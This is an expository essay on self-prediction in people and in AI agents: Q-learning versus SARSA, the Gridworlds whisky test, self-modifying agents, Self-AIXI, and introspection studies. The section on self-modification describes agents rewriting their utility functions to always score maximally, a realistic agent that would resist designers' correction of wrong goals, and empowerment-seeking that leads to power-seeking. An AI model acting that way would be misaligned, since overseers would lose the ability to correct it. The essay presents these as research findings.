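Oprea replies that the link between a person's errors with mirrors and with lotteries is about as strong among participants who made no mistakes in training. This is a good answer to the charge of misunderstanding, because these participants are the least likely to have confused the two tasks. But it does not show how much of the distortion in lotteries is a mistake. The link could arise because people who are bad at valuing mirrors are also bad at valuing lotteries, even if everyone also has some taste for long shots. Measuring that taste would require comparing the average size of the two distortions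 among people who clearly understood both tasks.

### Where tastes still explain more

Noise is a good explanation for caution that persists at tiny stakes, choices that reverse when the same outcomes are described as losses, and distortions that grow when the arithmetic gets harder. *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2022) also uses noise to explain why the size of the stakes affects people's attitude to risk more when they put a dollar value on a lottery than when they choose between two options, even though a taste for risk should not depend on how an experimenter asks about it.

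In an experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, people became more cautious as real stakes rose to hundreds of dollars, which noisy coding alone does not predict. Khaw and colleagues accept that extra money matters less to people as they get richer, and that this becomes important when the stakes are high. Someone may understand the odds perfectly well and insure her house because she doesn't want to be ruined.

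Loss aversion is harder to classify. Many people refuse an even-odds bet unless the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. Khaw and colleagues can reproduce this, but only by assuming that people expect gains and losses to vary in different ways. They leave testing that assumption to later work. Oprea's mirrors suggest that part of loss aversion is a mistake, although that evidence is disputed.

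The clearest evidence that impatience is a taste is that some people pay to restrict their own choices. Gabaix and Laibson's agent would restrict hers only if someone paid her, but some of the workers in *Self-Control at Work* chose contracts that could only lower their pay. Gabaix and Laibson respond that such behaviour is uncommon in real markets and that most experiments find little willingness to pay for commitment. However, people who are naive about their present bias would not pay for commitment either, so the lack of demand does not show that their impatience comes from poor foresight. Gabaix and Laibson also say that noisy foresight exists alongside present bias.

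Poor foresight is also an unlikely explanation when the tempting option is close and familiar. Someone standing outside a doughnut shop knows how a doughnut tastes, and she may have a clear idea of how she will feel afterwards. If she planned not to go in but does anyway, a better estimate of either would probably not have stopped her.

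## What happens when an artificial agent plans as though it will never err?

Just as the driver who trusted her impressions of potholes was wrong about how well she could see, an artificial agent can be wrong about how reliably it will act. In some programs this mistake comes from a single term in a formula, so researchers can change that term and see how the agent's behaviour changes.

### Two learning rules

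In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error how to collect numerical rewards. Many of these programs keep a table of values, in which Q(s, a) estimates the total reward the agent will get if it takes action a in situation s and carries on from there. Suppose it takes a in s, receives a reward r and ends up in a new situation, s′. It then corrects the entry for the step it has just taken. Two well-known rules for doing this are *Q-learning* and *SARSA*:

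- Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]
- SARSA: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α sets the size of the correction and γ is the discount factor. In Q-learning, max Q(s′, ·) is the value of the best action in the new situation, whether or not the agent takes it. In SARSA, a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

The two rules would agree if the agent always took the action with the highest value. But an agent usually has to try other actions now and then to find out whether they are better. A common method is to take the best-looking action 90% of the time and pick at random from all the actions the other 10%.

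Q-learning values each step as though the agent will make no random moves afterwards, while SARSA takes the random moves into account. Unlike some other agents, neither keeps a separate self-model, but each has a forecast of the agent's own policy built into its learning rule. Q-learning's forecast is false as long as the agent keeps making random moves.

### Along the edge of a cliff

The standard illustration comes from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). An agent has to cross a grid four squares high and twelve wide, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff. Each ordinary step gives a reward of −1, while stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest route runs along the cliff's edge and takes 13 steps.

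If 10% of the agent's moves are random and there are four directions, it has a 2.5% chance of stepping off at each square beside the cliff. Over ten such squares, the chance of falling is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%.

To see how the rules treat this risk, suppose the agent has just moved onto an edge square five steps from the goal. The table shows its options there and the values Q-learning eventually learns for them without discounting.

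| Next move | Value | Chance that the agent makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Right, towards the goal | −5 | 92.5% |
| Up | −7 | 2.5% |
| Left | −7 | 2.5% |
| Down, off the cliff | −113 | 2.5% |

Q-learning uses only the value of the best next move, so it values the step onto this square at −1 − 5 = −6. SARSA uses the value of whichever move comes next, so its estimate from the same table would average −1 − 7.8 = −8.8. The random moves account for the difference of 2.8, which adds up to about 28 over all ten edge squares. A path one or two rows further from the cliff is only two or four steps longer, so SARSA learns to take a path away from the edge.

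When Sutton and Barto ran both programs, Q-learning learned to follow the edge and SARSA learned the longer, safer path. Q-learning's route was better in principle, but Q-learning earned less per attempt because it sometimes fell off.

Falling does not teach a Q-learning agent to stay away from the edge. Each fall confirms that stepping down is a terrible move, which the table already shows, but leaves the value of walking along the edge unchanged, because Q-learning computes that value as though the next move will always be the best one. The agent is a little like the overconfident student, who could explain every bad result without questioning her own ability.

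Q-learning's values correctly describe the best route for an agent that never moves at random. If the random moves gradually die out, both programs end up on the edge path. If a designer switches off the random moves after training, Q-learning already has the right route, while SARSA's is needlessly cautious. Q-learning's values are wrong only for an agent that keeps making random moves. SARSA makes just as many random moves, but it makes them where they usually lose it a step or two instead of 100.

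### A drink that makes the agent clumsy

The agent on the cliff has a constant level of unreliability, but in a test from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), the agent can make itself less reliable. It gets 50 points for reaching a gold coin and loses 1 point for every step it takes. A flask of whisky on the way is worth 5 points. If the agent drinks it, 90% of its moves become random, so it picks its best move only about a third of the time and takes far longer to reach the gold.

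The researchers trained the same deep-learning program with each rule. The Q-learning version drank the whisky, and the SARSA version learned to avoid it. Both received the same reward of 5 for drinking, though an onlooker might conclude that the first agent liked whisky more. The first agent drank because Q-learning calculated the drink's value as though the agent could still walk straight to the gold afterwards.

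Leike and colleagues attributed the result to the difference between *off-policy* methods such as Q-learning, which learn about a policy other than the one the agent is following, and *on-policy* methods such as SARSA. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this difference does not explain it. They distinguished the action an agent's policy selects from the action the agent carries out, which may differ if the agent is drunk or damaged. SARSA's a′ could then be either the action carried out, in an "empirical" version, or a fresh action drawn from the agent's policy as though nothing could interfere with it, in a "virtual" version.

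Both versions are on-policy, yet virtual SARSA drinks the whisky and empirical SARSA doesn't. Langlois and Everitt proved that if Q-learning and virtual SARSA try every action often enough, both learn the values that would be right if nothing ever altered the agent's actions. They confirmed the difference in 15 training runs on a smaller grid, where they biased drunken moves away from the gold. Another method, which tries out whole policies and keeps those that earn the most reward, also avoided the drink. It only compares total rewards, so it has no built-in forecast that could be false.

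Even empirical SARSA accounts for only some of its errors. Its value estimates reflect interference with later actions but assume that the present action will be carried out. In some cases, it also has no stable policy to converge to. In one of Langlois and Everitt's examples, the environment replaces the agent's third action with a bad one, but only if the agent is certain to choose the third. Whatever policy the agent adopts, its values then favour a different one, a problem similar to the one the contrarian program caused for its predictor.

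Q-learning normally records the move that the drunken agent carried out. If it recorded the move that the agent attempted instead, it would learn to avoid the whisky. It would treat the stumbling as part of the world, as though the floor were slippery, and learn how much reward the stumbling loses. The same change would make it keep clear of the cliff. This works only if the interference depends on the action that the agent attempts at that moment, and not on its policy as a whole.

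Researchers still use the whisky test, now with language model agents, as in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026). *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes the whisky to the agent only as an "item" worth 5, so the agent has to learn from experience what drinking it does.

### Agents that choose their own successors

Drinking whisky is a crude way for an agent to change its own behaviour, which a program that can edit its own code could do directly. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models this by giving every action two parts: what the agent does in the world and the policy that will choose its next action. The agent can keep its present policy or install a different one. In a second version of the model, it replaces its utility function instead.

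What happens depends on how the agent values its options:

| Type of agent | Forecasts its later actions from | Judges them by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Its present policy, even if it installs another | Its present goals | May damage itself by accident |
| Hedonistic | Either its present or its new policy | The goals it will have by then | Gives itself goals that anything satisfies |
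| Realistic | The policy it installs | Its present goals | Makes only harmless changes |

In an invented example, an agent earns 1 at every step by pulling a lever, and its discount factor is 0.9. Pulling the lever forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The agent can also pull the lever once and install a policy that never pulls it again. A realistic agent sees that this is worth only 1 and keeps its present policy. An ignorant agent assumes that its present policy will keep making its decisions, so both options look worth 10 and it may pick either. Everitt and colleagues prove that ignorant agents are always indifferent in this way. Someone who saw the agent install the new policy might think it had stopped caring about the lever, when it had only failed to foresee how the policy would change its actions.

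A hedonistic agent has a different problem, because it judges the future by the goals it will have then. Everitt and colleagues describe a program built to win at chess by typing its moves into a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command replacing its utility function with one that always returns the maximum. A hedonistic agent uses the command, because it will then rate every later position as perfect. It does so even if it correctly predicts that it will play terribly afterward.

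For a realistic agent that optimises perfectly, the option to rewrite itself is harmless. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that the agent's present policy is the best one by its present goals.
2. Suppose it considers installing a successor that would choose worse after some possible observation.
3. The agent gives every observation some probability and correctly forecasts what the successor would do, so it expects less from the successor than from its present policy.
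4. A perfect optimiser therefore does not install it. Any successor that it does install must choose as well as the agent itself would have done.
5. The same argument applies to the successor when it considers a successor of its own, and so on.

The agent may still change its code, for instance to run faster, as long as its choices are no worse. But the proof assumes the agent knows exactly what each change would do. Everitt and colleagues leave it to later work to study agents that have to learn this.

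A realistic agent may also be inconvenient for its designers. If they gave it the wrong goals, it would resist correction. It might also remove its own random exploration, since random moves usually lower the reward it expects. At the cliff, it could eliminate the 10% of its moves that are random and walk safely along the edge, but it would then stop discovering anything new.

### When the optimiser is slightly imperfect

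Tětek and colleagues apply the same model to their four kinds of limited agent. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, so with a discount factor of 0.9 an agent cannot lose more than 10. The table shows the most utility an agent can lose to each imperfection when the error, ε, is 0.01.

| Imperfection | Greatest possible loss | With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses slightly worse than the best option | ε / γᵗ⁻¹ at step t, up to 1 / (1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, 0.13 at step 25, 1.75 at step 50, 10 from step 67 |
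| Has slightly wrong goals | 2ε / (1 − γ) | 0.2 |
| Has slightly wrong beliefs about its environment | 2 / (1 − γ) − 2 / (1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 |
| Discounts the future too steeply | A longer formula | 0.84, if the right discount factor is 0.91 |

Each figure is the loss from that step onwards, valued as of that step. The last three do not grow with time. An agent with slightly wrong goals still optimises perfectly for those goals, so it never installs a successor that would serve them worse. It may judge an option worth 0.98 per step to be as good as one worth 1. If it always takes the worse option, it loses 0.02 per step, or 0.2 in total.

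Wrong beliefs can do more harm because a mistake about the environment can cut off an agent's rewards for good. Suppose one button is safe, but pressing another has a 2% chance of stopping all later rewards. An agent that puts the chance at 1% for both has no reason to avoid the dangerous one. If it presses that button at every step, it loses about 1.5 in reward on average.

The loss from impatience depends heavily on how impatient the agent is. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can choose either full reward for seven steps and nothing afterwards, or nothing for seven steps and full reward ever after. It takes the first option, which it values at 5.2 against 4.8. Someone with a discount factor of 0.99 would value the first option at only 6.8 and the second at 93.

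### Does the agent foresee its own errors?

The imperfect optimiser gets worse even though no version assumes that the next will choose perfectly. In their proofs, Tětek and colleagues calculate the value of every choice from the policies that will actually be in control at each later step, so that value already includes the effect of the agent's later errors. An agent with an error of 0.01 makes a choice whose value is at most 0.01 below the best available, given how its successors will actually behave.

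The loss grows because of discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts for only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start, so an agent that tolerates a loss of ε at the start can accept a loss of ε / γᵗ⁻¹ at step t. When γ is 0.9, this loss grows by a ninth at every step.

Tětek and colleagues show that the loss can be this large by describing a chain of policies, each of which installs the next. With the figures above, these policies do the right thing for 66 steps and then never do anything useful again. At step 1, everything after step 66 is worth less than 0.01, so the first policy can foresee the collapse and still fall within its tolerance, even though anyone who depends on the agent at step 67 loses all the value it could have provided from then on.

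A correct self-model would therefore not prevent this decline, but it does prevent a faster one. If the agent assumed that every later version would choose perfectly, it would be in the same position as Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent. Any successor would look as good as any other, so it could lose all 10 by step 2, whereas an agent with correct forecasts could lose only about 0.011 by then.

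An agent could know how precise it must be to avoid the decline and still be unable to achieve that precision. To keep the possible loss at step 67 down to 0.01, the first version would have to choose within about 0.00001 of the best option. Caring more about the future slows the decline but does not stop it. With an error of 0.01, the agent can lose everything by step 9 if its discount factor is 0.5, and by step 918 if it is 0.99.

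Whether the decline matters depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers care that much less about later steps, they lose no more than 0.01 by their own standard. But designers often add discounting only because planning far ahead takes too much computing power. In that case, the agent ignores losses that the designers care about.

Tětek and colleagues contrast these agents with ones that cannot modify themselves, whose performance does not decline in this way. The contrast depends on holding the fixed agent to the 0.01 standard in every situation, but the self-modifying agent only at the start. A fixed program could also work for 66 steps and then stop, and it would look just as good at step 1. Still, the contrast makes sense if the errors come from the agent's machinery. Fixed machinery is as accurate at step 67 as at step 1, whereas a self-modifying agent may have replaced its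 machinery with something worse. This suggests testing every new version against the same standard, since any version that passed would lose at most 0.01 from that point on.

### What a worst case can tell us

The agent that stops at step 67 is an artificial example, built to lose as much as the theorem allows. An error of 0.01 does not in itself lead an agent to adopt such a policy. Tětek and colleagues also assume that the agent can rewrite itself in any way at any time, and that nobody corrects it.

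The bounds may look milder than they are, because they limit the imperfect optimiser's loss only on average. Suppose the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing a certain signal at the first step, after which one wrong move forfeits all later reward, worth 9. A successor that always makes this wrong move loses only 0.009 on average, so the agent can install it and stay within its tolerance, even though the successor loses almost all the reward when the signal appears.

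For wrong goals and wrong beliefs, Tětek and colleagues also analyse cases in which the errors are random instead of as harmful as possible. With the same figures, the average loss is at least 0.05 for wrong goals and 0.11 for wrong beliefs, so the worst-case bounds do not greatly overstate the loss in those cases. The paper gives no such result for the imperfect optimiser, and it does not establish how fast an agent would decline if it made random errors in choosing its successors.

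## Can an artificial agent learn its own policy by observing itself?

A self-modifying agent loses less if it correctly forecasts what its successors will do. The models in the previous section give the agent this forecast, but a real agent would have to obtain it. It could do so by learning about its own behaviour from a record of its past actions, in the same way that it learns about the rest of the world. The main theoretical model of such an agent is Self-AIXI, a variation on the ideal agent AIXI.

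### An agent with no doubts about itself

AIXI starts without knowing which environment it is in. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives each one a weight, usually favouring simpler environments. After each observation, it raises the weights of the environments that predicted the observation well and lowers the weights of the others. Its model of the world is the weighted mixture of all these environments, written ξ (xi).

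AIXI takes the action a with the highest Q(a, π\*), the value of taking a now and then following π\*, the best policy for ξ. It has no uncertainty about its later actions because it assumes that it will always choose the best one. Q-learning wrongly makes the same assumption beside the cliff, but AIXI is right to make it because it has unlimited computing power and searches through every possible future again at each step.

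No real machine can do this. A program that approximated AIXI with a shorter search would sometimes miss the best action, but it would plan as though it never did. If the walker planned this way, he would be certain that he would walk past the bar, so he would always take the short cut. AIXI is also a poor model of an agent that is part of its world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examine this failing mathematically in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

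### Learning from one's own record

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replaced most of AIXI's search with a forecast. Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps AIXI's mixture of environments and adds a mixture of policies that might be its own. Each policy π has a weight ω(π | h), which depends on the history h of everything the agent has done and observed. The mixture, written ζ (zeta), gives the probability that the agent will take action a:

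ζ(a | h) = Σ ω(π | h) · π(a | h)

The probability that policy π takes action a after history h is π(a | h). After each action, the agent multiplies each policy's weight by π(a | h) / ζ(a | h), so a policy gains weight if it gave that action a higher probability than ζ did.

A hypothetical program assigns a probability of 0.5 to being careful, which means checking its work 90% of the time, and 0.5 to being hasty, which means checking 30% of the time. Its predicted probability of checking is therefore 0.6. After it checks once, the probability it assigns to being careful rises to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.75, and its predicted probability of checking next time also rises to 0.75.

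Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest value of

Q(a, ζ) = Σ ω(π | h) Σ w(ν | h) · Q(a, π, ν)

where w(ν | h) is the weight of environment ν and Q(a, π, ν) is the value of taking a and then following π in that environment. The only change from AIXI is that ζ has replaced π\*. Self-AIXI chooses the best action for the present and assumes that its mixture of policies will govern everything afterwards. In this it is like SARSA, which also values a step by what the agent tends to do next. Wyeth and colleagues think that human planning is arguably similar, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

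The agent can improve without planning far ahead. Because it takes the best action available, it does at least as well at each step as it would by acting on its own forecast. It then adds the better action to its record and comes to expect more such actions from itself. Catt and colleagues compared rough, computable versions of Self-AIXI and AIXI in five environments. The Self-AIXI version did better in three and equally well in the other two. They also see an advantage for safety, because people could inspect the agent's forecast of itself separately from its beliefs about the world.

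### The agent has to be on its own list

Self-AIXI can learn to predict itself if its list of policies includes the one it follows, with a weight above zero. This is the grain of truth condition applied to the agent's own behaviour.

An agent can quickly learn to predict its own actions even if it initially gives its true policy only a small weight. Suppose the true policy is deterministic and starts with a weight of 1/1,000. The agent can then give its actual next action a probability of one half or less at most nine times, however long it runs. After ten such surprises, the probability it had given to its whole record would be at most 1/1,024. But the true policy gives that record a probability of 1, so its initial weight alone keeps the agent's probability for the record at 1/1,000 or more.

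Getting the agent's policy onto the list is difficult because the policy depends on the list. In a hypothetical case, an agent stands outside a room with two buttons, worth +10 and −10, and can press only one. Staying out is worth 0. The agent knows what the buttons do, so if it were inside, it would press the +10 button.

Suppose the agent's list contains only one policy, which is to stay out but press the bad button if it is ever inside. Going in then looks worth −10, so the agent stays out. Its actual policy, which is to stay out but press the good button if it is ever inside, is missing from the list.

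One fix is to add the missing policy, say with a weight of 0.6. Going in now looks worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, so the agent goes in. Its actual policy is now to go in and press the good button, and that policy is missing too. Adding a third policy solves the problem in this small case, but in general each addition may change the agent's behaviour again.

Catt and colleagues describe an easy way to include a mixture in the list it summarises. This works because adding an average to a set of numbers leaves the average unchanged. However, Self-AIXI's policy differs from its mixture ζ, because the agent takes the best action according to ζ instead of acting as ζ predicts. Catt and colleagues assume that the agent's policy is on the list and leave finding lists for which this is true to later work.

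Wyeth and colleagues supply one, using a reflective oracle, the hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may consult it. Their list contains every policy that a program can compute with the oracle's help. Such a program can compute a suitable mixture of these policies and then the best action according to that mixture, so Self-AIXI's own policy is on the list. When two actions look equally good, the agent may have to choose between them at random, much as the oracle had to randomise its answers about the contrarian program. The construction still works if the environment can consult the oracle, so the environment can contain other agents of the same kind.

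### The room it never enters

A grain of truth does not guarantee that the agent will behave well. Suppose the agent outside the room is certain that it will stay out, and is 70% sure that it would press the bad button if it were inside. Going in looks worth

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−10) = −4

so it stays out. In fact it would press the good button. It gives this true policy a weight of 0.3, far more than it needs for fast learning, but it never learns that the policy is its own. Both of the policies it is considering predict that it will stay out, so staying out is no evidence for either. Its forecasts of what it will do are perfect, and its forecast of what it would do inside stays wrong forever.

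The agent is in a similar position to the pessimistic planner who kept her trainer, except that it has no real weakness to worry about. It would have done better to assume, as AIXI does, that it would choose well. An onlooker might think the agent does not want the 10.

Catt and colleagues argue that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI. As the agent learns to predict itself, the gap between its best action and its usual action closes, until it can't gain by changing any single action. A policy that no single change can improve in any situation is optimal. But the agent learns only about the situations it gets into, which don't include the room.

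To cover the other situations, Catt and colleagues assume that the agent is "sensible off-policy". In the proof, this means that the gap between the best possible value and the value of what the agent expects itself to do must not be much larger after an action the agent avoids than after the actions it takes. Outside the room, the agent could get 10 and expects 0, so the gap is 10. Inside, it could get 10 and expects −4, so the gap is 14. With a discount factor of 0.9, the proof allows the gap to grow by less than about 11%, but here it grows by at least 40%. Catt and colleagues conjecture that the assumption holds except in exotic cases, but the room doesn't seem very exotic. According to Wyeth and colleagues, nobody had shown that the assumption holds for any combination of policies and environments.

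Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, call this an ad hoc assumption and show how to avoid it. They credit Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, with noticing that the original proof relied on unjustified assumptions. Their version of Self-AIXI makes random moves with a small probability τ, like the agents at the cliff. They prove that if this agent has a grain of truth, its performance eventually comes close to the best possible, with the remaining gap depending on τ.

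Suppose the agent can visit the room every day and makes one move in ten at random. At first it values going in at −3.6, allowing for its random moves, and goes in only by accident, on about one day in twenty. Once inside, it presses the good button 95% of the time. The first time it sees itself press the good button, its confidence that it is a good chooser rises from 30% to 89%, and it now values going in at about 7. From then on, it goes in whenever it is not making a random move.

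Kim and Lee's proof uses the same idea. With four actions and one random move in ten, as at the cliff, every action has a probability of at least 2.5%, so any particular series of five actions has a probability of at least 0.025⁵, or about one in 100 million. The agent's forecasts become accurate on average across everything it might do. Because every action remains possible, the forecasts must also become accurate for the actions it usually avoids.

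The proof does not establish how long this takes. For a related agent in the same paper, the proof allows at most one random move in 1,000 if the agent is to come within 0.1 of the best value, on a scale from 0 to 1 with a discount factor of 0.9. At that rate, an agent that could visit the room every day would enter it by accident about once in 2,000 days.

Random moves can also be dangerous. Catt and colleagues chose a weaker standard of success partly because of an earlier proof that any agent guaranteed to find the best policy in every environment is also guaranteed to die. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, agree that a practical Self-AIXI needs an explicit way to explore. They propose rewarding it for reaching situations where it has many options and can control what happens, and they warn that this would lead it to seek power.

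AIXI would walk into the room without any exploration, but its mistakes about the world can last in the same way. If it believed that both buttons were probably harmful, it would stay out and never learn whether it was right. Kim and Lee cite a proof that no agent without randomness, including AIXI, is guaranteed to end up close to the best possible value in every environment.

Their related agent, AIQI, can mistake another agent's habits for its own. It directly predicts how much reward will follow each action, without separate models of the world and itself. If it learns from another agent's record, it may value each action as though that agent will make the later choices. For instance, if the record came from an agent that always pressed the bad button, AIQI could expect −10 from going in. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail in this way where AIXI would succeed.

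### When is one's own choice evidence?

Self-AIXI treats its actions as evidence about its policy. An agent can make serious mistakes if it also treats them as evidence about the world. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain in *Shaking the foundations* how this happens to a program that learns by predicting experts' actions and then acts on its predictions.

In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to have the prize. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A program studies records of many such choices, which show the box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand. It learns that experts open each box half the time and always find the prize.

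The program works well as a predictor. When it observes an expert opening box 1, it correctly predicts that the prize is there. But when the program has to choose for itself, it imitates the experts by picking one of the two boxes at random, since experts open each box equally often. It then treats its own pick as though an expert had made it, and predicts with certainty that the prize is in whichever box it picked.

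The mistake is in one step of the calculation. Let p₁ be the probability of opening box 1 if the prize is in box 1, and p₂ the probability of opening box 1 if the prize is in box 2. After box 1 is the pick, the probability that it contains the prize is

½ × p₁ / (½ × p₁ + ½ × p₂)

| Who opens box 1 | p₁ | p₂ | Probability that the prize is in box 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The program, treating its pick as an expert's | 1 | 0 | 1 |
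| The program, treating its pick as an intervention | ½ | ½ | ½ |

An *intervention* is an action that someone sets from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes. The expert's choice depends on where the prize is, but the program's does not, so p₁ and p₂ must be equal. They cancel, and the probability stays at one half. Ortega and colleagues write that an agent cannot learn from its own actions, "but only from their effects". Here, the program can still learn from what it finds in the box.

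If the experts sometimes make mistakes, the delusion builds more gradually. Suppose they open the right box 90% of the time, and the program makes several picks without looking inside. After picking box 1 once, it is 90% sure that the prize is there, which gives it an 82% chance of picking box 1 again. If it does, its confidence rises to almost 99%, although it has learned nothing about either box. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot with the same problem, which says that cheeseburgers are on the menu and then takes its own sentence as evidence that they are.

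The delusion does not arise if the program has access to everything the expert saw, or if it can identify the task from its observations. The program would also be right to treat its pick as evidence of the prize's location if the prize always went into whichever box it picked. A program therefore needs information about cause and effect to determine whether to treat its own actions as evidence. Ortega and colleagues say training can teach a program to make this distinction. They compare this distinction to a brain mechanism that tracks a person's own movements, which may be why people can't tickle themselves.

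The program's mistake can also be described as a false self-model. It assumes that whoever opens a box knows where the prize is, which is false when the program opens one itself. If it modeled its own pick as random, it would set p₁ and p₂ each to one half and get the right answer from the ordinary formula, with no special case for its own pick.

The same question affects how Self-AIXI should value an action. The formula for Q(a, ζ) above uses the policy weights from before the agent takes action a, which Wyeth and colleagues think was probably a slip. In their definition, the agent updates the weights as though it had already taken the action it is considering. This makes the agent follow evidential decision theory, while the original formula is closer to causal decision theory.

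The change can reverse the agent's decision. Suppose the agent outside the room is still 70% sure that it would press the bad button, but thinks that good choosers go in 70% of the time and bad choosers only 10%. The original formula values going in at −4. The revised formula treats going in as evidence that the agent is a good chooser, so the weight of "good chooser" rises from 0.3 to 0.3 × 0.7 / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.75, and going in is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5. The revised formula leads to the better choice here, but only because the agent associates going in with choosing well. With the opposite association, it could stay out of a room where it would have done well.

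*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds this kind of evidence into the agent's whole view of the world. Its *embedded Bayesian agent* gives weights to whole universes, each of which includes the agent itself, instead of keeping separate mixtures for its environment and its policy. It predicts its own actions along with everything else. Its actions can therefore change its beliefs about other agents, and their actions can change its beliefs about itself.

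This matters when agents resemble each other, as copies of the same AI model do. Suppose two copies each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. An agent that treats the other copy's choice as fixed always does better by refusing. An embedded agent that is 90% sure the other copy will match its choice expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from refusing. It cooperates whenever it thinks the chance of a match is above 5/7, or about 71%.

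The program with the boxes and the agent with the twin both treat their own choices as evidence. Only the agent has a good reason to, because it and its twin run the same program, while the boxes program's pick has no connection with where the prize is. Causal decision theorists would reply that the agent's cooperating still doesn't cause the twin to cooperate, and that the agent gives up a gain whatever the twin does. Meulemans and colleagues argue that evidential reasoning is rational for agents that are part of their world, but their proofs establish how such agents behave and do not settle the dispute.

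Meulemans and colleagues also prove that an agent that favours simple universes will expect other agents to resemble it to some degree, because a universe has a shorter description if its agents have something in common. Like Self-AIXI, these agents need a grain of truth, but theirs must cover the whole universe, including themselves. Meulemans and colleagues construct a predictor that provides this grain of truth without using a reflective oracle.

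If embedded agents' priors contain a grain of truth, each agent eventually acts nearly optimally given its own beliefs. Those beliefs may still be wrong about how closely the agents' choices are connected, unless further conditions hold. For example, an agent that always cooperates, and always sees its partner cooperate, never learns whether the partner would have cooperated even if the agent had refused.

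## How well do people and language models know how they choose?

Self-AIXI predicts itself from a complete record of what it has done. People remember their choices less reliably, but most would say they also know by introspection why they made them. Psychologists have argued for about fifty years over whether this is true, and researchers have recently begun to study similar questions in language models.

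An agent may be able to predict what it will do, report the process behind a choice, or use either kind of knowledge to choose better. These abilities are easy to confuse, but an agent can have one without another. Lloyd could have predicted his lunch order from his past orders without knowing what drew him to the dish. A house-hunter may know exactly how she weighs a garden against a short commute and still be wrong about whether she will move this year. A smoker may correctly predict and explain her next cigarette, yet fail to use that knowledge to avoid smoking it.

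The studies of gym members and of unpleasant work tested prediction. Most experiments on introspection test reports.

### Reasons that sound right

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. They proposed that people explain a choice by naming a cause that seems plausible, much as a stranger would. These explanations would often be right, because many causes are obvious, but would miss any cause that seems far-fetched.

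In one study by Nisbett and Wilson, 52 shoppers looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave the position of the stockings as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. The position effect also appeared when 378 people compared four different nightgowns. The researchers found it by accident while trying, without success, to influence people with the smell of the garments.

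In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions such as "name a detergent". Students who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, learning the related word pairs raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the word pairs but hardly ever mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. When asked directly, about a third agreed that the word pairs had probably affected their answers.

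People also credited things that had made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson describe an older experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to join two hanging cords that they could not reach at the same time. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When someone was stuck, Maier set a cord moving as though by accident, and most people then solved the problem within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even when he pressed them. Some had earlier watched him twirl a weight on a cord, which did not help them solve the problem. All of them said that the twirling had helped and that the moving cord had not.

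Similarly, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib from some versions made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said that it had added to the impact, and students who had not read it predicted almost the same effect as the readers reported. This supports Nisbett and Wilson's theory, since both groups gave the same wrong answer even though only one could draw on the experience of reading the description.

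Nisbett and Wilson said they had mostly picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also said their own guesses about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Even so, they studied influences that were slight, easy to overlook or absent, so their results cannot show how often people are wrong about the main reasons for an ordinary choice.

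Most of these experiments also show only what influenced a group, so it is hard to say that any one person was mistaken. If 10% of students would have given the expected word without the cue and 20% gave it with the cue, about half of the cued students who gave it would have done so anyway. A student who answered "Tide" and explained that his mother used it may therefore have been right about his reason.

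### Defending a choice one did not make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) used a card trick to check individual answers. The experimenter showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, he handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the participant had picked it. Three times in the series, he secretly handed over the other photograph instead.

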